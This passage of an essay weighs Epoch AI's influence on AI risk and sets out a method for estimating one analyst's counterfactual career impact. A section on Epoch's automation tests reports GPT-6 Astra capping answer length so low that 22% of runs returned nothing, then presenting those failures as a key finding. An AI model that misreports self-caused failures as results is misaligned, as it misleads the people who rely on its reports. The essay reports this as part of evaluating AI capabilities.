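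Epoch AI held that it had never required its staff to share one position. Sevilla wrote that he was glad to employ people with different beliefs about AI and to part ways when their paths diverged, and that if departing staff wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch, the organization might negotiate a fair price. Coefficient, the largest donor, does not seem to have considered Mechanize a reason to stop funding Epoch. It made by far its biggest grant to Epoch a year and a half after the departures.

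It's hard to say how much Mechanize has sped up AI development. The market for training environments is crowded. Fortune (2026) reported that Deeptune, which builds similar simulations of accounting and customer support work, had raised $43 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz. A company profile beside Mechanize's job advert listed five employees. If Mechanize had never existed, its customers could have bought from others, though perhaps later or with worse results. Its founders might also have started the same company without working at Epoch first. Barnett and his colleagues publicly argued for unusual views on AI risk while they were there.

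The same doubts apply to an Epoch co-founder who left to work on safety. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which studies scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing aims of their own) and tests models for dangerous behaviour. If Mechanize counts against Epoch, Apollo should count in its favour, but only to the extent that Epoch helped bring it about, and Hobbhahn might have founded it anyway.

Four people left for Mechanize and one for Apollo, but those numbers don't show which organisation has had more effect. Someone estimating the value of a job in trends research has to include some chance that a colleague will leave to do something very helpful or very harmful. Five departures from one institute are too few to say which is more likely.

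### Data that makes people race

In explaining his grant on Manifund, Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, worried that Epoch's data draws more people into the AI race. He compared this to the discovery of scaling laws, which showed more people what they could achieve by training larger models. He also worried that clearer data worsens competitive pressure by showing people when they are losing.

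Nanda thought both effects were probably small, because the importance of AI is already widely accepted and the leading companies learn less from Epoch than outsiders do. He stressed that this was not his area of expertise, and he gave only a token amount.

AI companies learn little about their own models from public estimates of chips, data centres and training compute, but they can learn more about their rivals'. OpenAI knows exactly how much computing it used for its latest model but has to guess at Anthropic's. Information about competitors is also the most likely to make a company hurry. But companies can buy such estimates from commercial analysts, so Epoch's free ones probably add only a little.

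If Nanda is right, some of Epoch's benefits shrink along with the harm, because a government that already knew AI was important did not need a chart to persuade it to regulate. Supporters can't easily claim that the data alerts regulators to AI's importance while assuming that everyone who might compete already knew about it. They could argue that companies follow AI more closely than legislators do, which may well be true. But governments can also compete, and an official who learns from Epoch how fast training compute is growing may respond with a safety law, a subsidy for data centres or both.

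One of Nanda's replies was that accurate data also helps the leader see that it is ahead, as happened with the Cold War "missile gap". In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of them and that the United States was ahead, which removed a false reason to race.

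Knowing that the missile gap ran in its favour did not stop the United States from deploying 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, announced the American lead in a speech, and some historians think this helped push the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to send missiles to Cuba the following year. The photographs that revealed the lead were secret, but Epoch publishes its data for everybody, so its effect may be closer to that of Gilpatric's speech.

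The comparison also depends on the leader having a large lead. The best Claude model is about four months ahead of OpenAI's on Epoch's index, and the uncertainty is wide enough that the order could be wrong. Anthropic could not conclude from this that it has time to slow down, and OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it can catch up. Accurate data makes a race less intense when developers have overestimated their rivals, but when the race is close, it may have no effect or make the race more intense.

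Nobody has documented a company or government that joined the AI race, or sped up its AI development, because of Epoch's data. Such influence would be hard to document, because the decision would have many causes and the people who made it would have little reason to credit the data.

### The dispute over Epoch's aims

Some critics see these cases mainly as signs that Epoch isn't trying to reduce risk. Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism and AI safety, had thought Epoch's purpose was to lower the risk of human extinction, and found out in 2025 that it was not. He pointed to OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, the departures to Mechanize and Sevilla's statements. Dickens felt bad about singling Epoch out, because it had been unusually open about its motives. He guessed that for every organisation as open as Epoch, at least three others pretend to care about extinction risk.

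Sevilla wrote that "on net I support faster development of AI" and put the chance that AI turns out to be bad for humans overall at 15%. He is not very worried about a violent takeover by AI. He worries more that a few people will control the technology, or that humans will gradually lose influence. He thinks AI goes better if many groups develop it and society adopts it step by step, and he opposes export controls. He also said he selfishly cared about his family and friends living to enjoy the benefits, since whether explosive growth comes in 10 years or 20 could make a big difference to older relatives. He called his beliefs brittle and said they had changed often. They were his own and not Epoch's.

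Much of this disagreement is about how much future people count. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the 8 billion alive. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths and that only people alive today matter. Delaying AI by a year is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If 100 billion future people count equally, the threshold falls to 60 million ÷ 108 billion, or about 0.06 points. Dickens, who gives future people full weight, thought faster development would be hard to justify even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million. He later accepted one objection to that figure, that a safe AGI might also protect humanity from other dangers. Sevilla gives more weight to people alive now, and would not endanger them for a small reduction in the chance that AI goes extremely badly in the long term.

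Critics also object to what Epoch leaves out. One complained that an episode of its podcast discussed AI replacing human workers within 5 to 10 years without mentioning the risks. Sevilla replied that Epoch's management had chosen not to discuss risk publicly or work on measuring it, because its members disagreed about the risk, feared losing readers who are sceptical of it, and thought the evidence was not good enough to write about. Nanda thought the omission mattered little, because listeners to such a specialised podcast have already heard the arguments. The critic answered that listeners who never hear well-informed people mention a risk may conclude that those people are not worried.

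Others defend the work regardless of Sevilla's motives. Nanda disagrees with some of his views but thinks that a better-informed public generally lowers risk and that Epoch informs the public well, though he was much less sure that FrontierMath had been good. Another commenter compared Epoch to a charity that gives cash to poor people, whose donors can believe it does good without a detailed theory of how each recipient will spend the money. Sevilla noted that both *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* rely heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with them. According to him, Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch mainly to get evidence for its own models of AI progress, and two senior people there had praised a paper on algorithms for that reason. If so, the work served its funder's purpose regardless of Sevilla's views on extinction.

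This defence works well for a database, because the figure for a model's training compute is equally useful to worried and enthusiastic readers. It works less well for decisions about which projects to take on, where motives do matter. Someone whose main aim was to reduce extinction risk might have turned down OpenAI's terms for FrontierMath, or refused to build a benchmark of computer use, the ability companies need to automate office work.

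Epoch AI is officially neutral on AI progress, so it takes on projects that may speed up or slow down development, provided that their main purpose is public understanding. This neutrality gives readers on both sides of the debate over AI progress a reason to trust its numbers, but it also means that Epoch would not refuse a project solely because it might speed up AI. A donor who cares about that risk can fund particular projects rather than Epoch as a whole, as Coefficient did with the data-centre tracker.

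## How to estimate the counterfactual impact of one analyst's career

An analyst who takes a job at Epoch has less choice over projects than a donor, who can fund a different project if they object to one. The analyst will work on much of what the institute takes on, and they give up whatever they would have done elsewhere. To judge whether the job lowers AI risk, they need to estimate their counterfactual impact. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), an article by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, defines this as the difference between the outcomes if a person takes a job and the outcomes if they don't.

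Nobody has measured most of the quantities that go into such an estimate. Writing it out still helps, because the analyst can see which guesses the answer depends on and look for evidence on those.

### An illustration with invented numbers

If an organisation with 21 staff removes 100 units of AI risk a year, where a unit is any fixed amount of risk, the average effect is 100 ÷ 21, or about 4.8 units per person per year.

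Suppose that if the analyst turned the job down, the organisation would hire someone else who did it 80% as well. The analyst then adds the remaining 20%, about 1 unit. If the post would stay empty, the analyst adds all 4.8 units. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected impact is 4.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 2.9 units.

The organisation may also do harm, for instance by helping developers build more capable models. If the harm comes to 30 units a year, or 1.4 per head, the analyst adds only 20% of that 1.4, because the replacement would have caused the other 80%. Applying the same 20% to both benefit and harm gives a net impact of (100 − 30) ÷ 21 × 0.2 = 0.7 units. Subtracting all 1.4 from the 1 unit of benefit would wrongly make the job look harmful, because only the benefit would be adjusted for the replacement.

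The analyst would also have done some good in another job, and the same discount for replacement applies there. Suppose the next-best offer is a job testing models for dangerous abilities. The average tester removes 6 units of risk a year, but the second-choice candidate would do 90% as well, so the analyst would add only 0.6. Going by the averages, testing is ahead of trends research by 6 to 3.3. After allowing for replacements, trends research is ahead by 0.7 to 0.6, but that difference is too small to decide between the two jobs.

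In one line,

yearly impact = (benefit − harm per head) × (1 − chance of a replacement × replacement's relative output) − impact of the next-best job

The table shows how the result changes with the organisation's net effect, before subtracting the next-best job.

| Organisation's net effect (units a year) | Replacement does 80% as well | Even chance that the post stays empty | Post stays empty |
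|---|---|---|---|
| +500 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 23.8 |
| +100 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| +20 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| −50 | −0.5 | −1.4 | −2.4 |

Replaceability changes the estimate by a factor of five in any row, but the organisation's effect changes it by far more and can reverse its sign. Someone who gives a 20% chance to an effect of +300, a 60% chance to +20 and a 20% chance to −150 gets an average of +42. Moving ten percentage points from the best case to the worst lowers the average to −3. The evidence on trends research is far too weak to show which of these two sets of guesses is more accurate.

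The analyst's own judgment can also make a difference that these averages don't show. Someone who had insisted on telling FrontierMath's contributors about OpenAI's involvement would have done some good that a less careful replacement would not have, even if the project as a whole did harm.

### What one more analyst adds

Dividing by 21 assumes that everyone accounts for the same share of the effect. A new analyst usually gets the next project on the list, which is probably less valuable than those already under way. Suppose the organisation's effect grows with the square root of its staff, so that doubling the effect takes four times as many people. The 21st person then adds

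100 × (1 − √(20 ÷ 21)) = 2.4 units

or half the average.

In January 2026, Epoch AI was seeking $3 million and said it could put another $10 million to good use. It described three investigations it would begin if someone funded them, on whether the cost of running a model of a given ability will keep falling, whether developers will run short of training data, and who uses AI and for what. Each would take about three months and end in a report. These projects are a better guide to what an extra analyst would have added that year than Epoch's well-known database, which it would have maintained anyway. Epoch did not connect any of the projects to a pending decision, so a candidate could reasonably ask who needed the answers.

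Part of an institute's influence also comes from its reputation. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch that all camps in the AI debate trust Epoch's work highly, and that people in federal policy circles in Washington don't suspect it of motivated reasoning. The first person to build such a reputation may have had a large effect, but the 22nd person to join mostly benefits from trust that already exists, and could lose some of it for everyone with one careless estimate.

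An analyst's effect is also unlikely to be spread evenly over projects. Epoch published just over 100 items in 2025, counting newsletters and podcast episodes, or about five per staff member. If one item in 50 changes an important decision, the average staff member would work on one about once every ten years. Most staff would then see no result for years, even if the institute were well worth funding.

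### Whether people or money are scarcer

Epoch spent $5 million in 2025 and reported 21 full-time staff, which comes to about $240,000 each. This figure covers computing, outside contributors and administration as well as salaries. The cost of a year's work by one person was probably higher, since spending grew 70% that year and the staff presumably grew too. If the staff averaged 17 people over the year, the cost was about $290,000 each.

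The analyst's estimate also depends on what would happen to the money if the post were empty. If the imaginary organisation had Epoch's budget, it would remove 20 units of risk per million dollars. Suppose donors could buy 10 units per million elsewhere. Leaving the post empty would free $240,000, which could remove 2.4 units elsewhere, so the analyst's net contribution would be 2.4 units instead of 4.8. This applies only if the organisation would return the money or donors would give less next time. If the money would sit in a bank account, 4.8 is closer to the truth.

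Epoch AI received $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That would cover four and a half years of spending at the 2025 rate. Spread over three years, it would pay for about 32 people at $240,000 each, about 50% more than Epoch reported for 2025. Epoch has not published how long the grant has to last, and Coefficient may give less in the next few years because of it.

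Epoch was already hiring before the grant. *The Epoch Brief* advertised for two designers in June and for people in research, engineering and operations in July. In October, Epoch had openings in research, design, product and media. Money was evidently not the only thing limiting growth, at least for those posts. But the openings don't show that good candidates were scarce, because any growing organisation has vacancies. Epoch's newsletters don't report how many people applied for each post or how long it took to fill.

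If an institute can pay for only a fixed number of analysts, hiring one good applicant means turning away another, and the gain is only the difference in quality between the two. If it has the money to hire everyone who meets its standard, each good applicant adds one more analyst. A large grant moves an institute towards the second case until something else runs short, probably managers' time to train newcomers. Such a grant also weakens the case for taking a well-paid job elsewhere and donating to Epoch, because a $240,000 donation adds little if Epoch already has more money than it can quickly spend on staff.

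### Who would have taken the job

80,000 Hours helped to popularise the replaceability argument but later gave it less weight. Its usual example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations but saves fewer than 100 extra lives, because another surgeon would otherwise have held the post. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it still called the argument good but doubted that it matters much when comparing real careers. It reasoned that when a candidate turns down a skilled job, employers often leave it unfilled because they have no suitable substitute.

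An analyst adds much less if the post would otherwise have gone to the second choice than if it would have stayed empty. Suppose applicants' ability follows a bell curve. The best of 10 applicants will on average be 0.54 standard deviations better than the second-best, and the best of 100 will be 0.36 better, so the number of applicants is less informative than it might seem. If interview results correlate 0.5 with later performance, and a standard deviation is worth 30% of the average analyst's output, the second choice would do about 93% as well as the first with 10 applicants and 96% as well with 100. The analyst would then add only 0.3 or 0.2 of the 4.8 units per head.

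If there is also a 10% chance that the second choice would have declined and left the post empty, the analyst's contribution with 100 applicants rises from 0.2 units to 0.6. That small chance adds more to the estimate than the analyst's edge over a good runner-up. But the bell curve may understate that edge. If a few analysts are many times as productive as the rest, the best candidate could be well ahead of the second.

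A candidate can learn something about their counterfactual impact by asking the hiring manager who came second, how close it was, and whether the organisation would otherwise have filled the post at all. The manager has a reason to flatter the candidate, so specific answers, such as how many finalists there were or how long the post has been open, deserve more weight than general ones.

An analyst's impact also depends on what the runner-up for the job does instead. If the runner-up takes another AI safety job that would have stayed empty, the analyst deserves some credit for that too. Suppose the runner-up has an even chance of taking such a job and would remove 2 units of risk a year in it. That adds 1 unit a year to the analyst's estimated impact, as much as the analyst contributes directly by removing 5 units a year where a replacement would have removed 4. The runner-up's work adds much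 less if they go to a bank or take a job that someone else would have filled.

Replaceability has a bad reputation partly because people have used it to excuse harmful work. Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, which discusses "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), accepts that counterfactual reasoning is sound in general but calls the replaceability argument highly suspect. In a comment on that post, Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, agreed that people misuse the idea by claiming that a harmful career does no net harm because someone else would have done the job. He denied that his organisation had ever argued this. The 2015 article also lists ignoring direct harm as a common mistake.

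The formula gives some support to the excuse that someone else would do the job, since a replacement who would do 80% as much harm cuts the analyst's share by four-fifths. But if the post would otherwise have stayed empty, the analyst's share is the full harm. Many people also believe they are responsible for harm they cause themselves, even if someone else would have caused it, and that belief doesn't depend on how replaceable they are. A person who thinks an institute speeds up dangerous AI can decline to work there for that reason alone.

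### Influence that is hard to trace

The organisation's yearly effect is the largest unknown in the formula, and evaluators of research institutes have struggled for decades to estimate such effects. In the 1970s the sociologist Carol Weiss studied how American officials used social science and found that a single study seldom settled a decision. More often, research changed how officials thought about a problem over several years, and they could not always name the studies responsible. She called this the "enlightenment" function of research and warned that shallow or outdated findings can spread in the same way.

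If Weiss's account applies to AI, a search for decisions that changed because of one chart will miss most of the influence of trends research. An official who assumes that AI abilities grow exponentially may have got that idea years ago from a graph they no longer remember. But claiming diffuse influence is also convenient for an institute that has no examples to show, so the claim needs a test that it could fail.

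One approach is contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed. An evaluator lists the links between the research and the result, gathers evidence on each, and then considers what else could explain the result. For the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, there is evidence for the first link, that Epoch's data was public in time, but no known document shows the second, that negotiators used it.

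Evaluators can also ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the research had mattered and if it had not. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that an analyst's figure changed a particular decision. The evaluator guesses that a memo from before the decision, using the figure to choose between options, would turn up in 30% of cases where the figure mattered and 2% of cases where it didn't. Finding such a memo raises the probability to

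(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 79%

A citation in the final document is weak evidence that a figure mattered. If a citation would appear in 90% of cases where the figure mattered and 60% of cases where it didn't, finding one raises the probability that it mattered from 20% to 27%. Failing to find much stronger evidence lowers that probability only from 20% to 15%.

Evaluators of advocacy campaigns use another method, the "bellwether" interview, that would have helped with Epoch's survey of its users. The interviewer asks influential people about a policy field without telling them beforehand which organisation or issue the evaluation concerns. If officials who set compute thresholds mention trend data unprompted, that is better evidence of influence than a favourable reply to an institute that asked how its work had helped.

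Even perfect evidence would not settle how to divide the credit. Epoch AI does not lobby or recommend policies, so it might estimate how many developers a threshold would cover but would leave others to argue for a change. Suppose that a regulator raises a threshold only because an analyst supplied such an estimate, an advocate pressed the issue and an official drafted the change, and that the new threshold removes 30 units of risk. The change needed all three people, so each has a counterfactual impact of 30 units, and these impacts add up to 90. Under the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, each would get 10. If instead two institutes could each have supplied the same estimate, neither has any counterfactual impact, but under the Shapley value each institute still gets 2.5 units, and the advocate and the official get 12.5 each.

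A person choosing a job should generally use the counterfactual figure, because the other people's choices are mostly fixed. A funder that pays all three people should not add their counterfactual figures together, because the total would be three times the actual impact.

A more basic objection is that such estimates look rigorous but rest on invented inputs. They also become huge very easily. If one unit is a one-in-ten-million cut in the chance of human extinction, each unit saves an average of 800 lives among the 8 billion people alive. Almost any job assumed to have a small effect on extinction therefore looks extremely valuable, even if its real effect is zero. The estimates are more useful for comparing two jobs in the same field, where an error in the size of the unit affects both equally. They can also show whether the ranking depends on something the candidate can investigate, such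 as whether the post would otherwise stay empty.

### Whether AI will do the job

An analyst's replacement could be an AI agent instead of a person. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks from Epoch's work, trying to get AI agents to do them.

| Task | What happened | When Ho expected even odds of success |
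|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters | The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong | Late 2027 |
| Write an article comparing the 421 forecasters' predictions with the results | After about 40 comments, Ho still preferred to rewrite it from scratch | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter | One agent copied the main text into the newsletter, but invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

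Ho gave AI a 5 or 10% chance of succeeding at each task by the end of 2026. He found the article easier to produce than the website, but expected AI to take longer to learn to write it, partly because good writing is hard for companies to measure and therefore hard to train for. He also argued that his job would still exist after AI could do all three tasks. If AI learned to prepare good podcast questions, for example, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the recording, and people often don't know what the next obstacle is until they reach it.

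In October Epoch expanded this into a formal test, giving six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. According to *The Epoch Brief*, each model got roughly the context of a new hire, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. Staff graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague's work.

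The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this does not put AI 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have passed the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

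Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of capabilities. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

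That last weakness matters a great deal for an analyst's prospects, because if a model can't recognise better work, a person still has to check the result and decide whether it is good enough to publish. An 82% score doesn't mean that the model does the job 82% as well as an analyst, because a chart with a serious error can be worse than no chart, especially for an institute whose readers rely on its accuracy. The model's weaknesses are also closely related to the most valuable part of the job, finding the figure on which a decision depends.

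Still, Claude's score rose 17 points in under a month, if Epoch graded both rounds alike. Epoch has already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. AI has improved just as quickly at freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best agent at the benchmark's release matched a paid professional on 2.5% of real freelance projects, while Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 when it released that model in November.

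Before AI replaces analysts, it will probably make each of them more productive. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, using one of two Claude models that METR assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If a similar gain applied to half of an analyst's work, the analyst would produce 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.8) = 1.29 times as much. But the extra projects would be lower priorities, so by the square-root rule used above, 29% more output from everybody would raise the organisation's effect by only about 13%.

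An estimate for one year can't simply be multiplied by the length of a career, because AI may take over the analyst's contribution. If the chance of that is 25% each year, ten years in the job are worth about 3.8 times the first year. This favours starting soon over long preparation, and it favours jobs that teach something useful beyond the job itself, such as how officials make decisions.

### What to record each year

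An analyst who takes the job can replace some of these guesses with observations if they first write down what they expect. The most useful thing to record is a specific decision, including who will make it, when, and which figure would change it. California's yearly review of its definition of a frontier model, which starts in 2027, is a good candidate. The analyst could write that the state's Department of Technology should reconsider the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold if most of the year's record-setting models fall below it. They could then estimate how many do, send the department the result, and check its recommendation for any sign that the estimate influenced it.

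An analyst can learn little from a single decision. If a figure has a 10% chance of changing any one decision, an analyst who names ten decisions a year still has a 35% chance of seeing no change in the first year and a 12% chance of seeing none in the first two. An analyst who names only two decisions a year would need ten years to learn as much as the other does in two, and AI may be doing the work by then.

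| What to record | What to write down in advance | Result that would justify leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Who decides, the date and the figure that would change the choice | None of 20 named decisions changes in two years |
| Duplication | Which other groups could publish the same figure | Others keep publishing it within weeks, equally well |
| AI's share of the work | Tasks that a model can't yet do to the institute's standard | Models do most of them, and the analyst has found no harder work that matters |
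| Harm | Which developers could use the work, and how | A developer uses it to build stronger models, and the institute accepts the same terms again |
| Next-best job | An outside offer, with the same discount for replacements | The outside offer comes out well ahead two years running |

Analysts have reason to overrate their own work, so a colleague at another organisation should judge whether a decision really changed. The record should also include work that changed no decisions, because counting only the successes would overstate the analyst's impact.

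The harm row should sometimes override the others. If the analyst comes to believe that the institute raises AI risk overall, being hard to replace becomes a reason to leave. In the table of invented numbers, leaving an organisation with an effect of −50 prevents the most harm, 2.4 units a year, when the analyst's post would stay empty.
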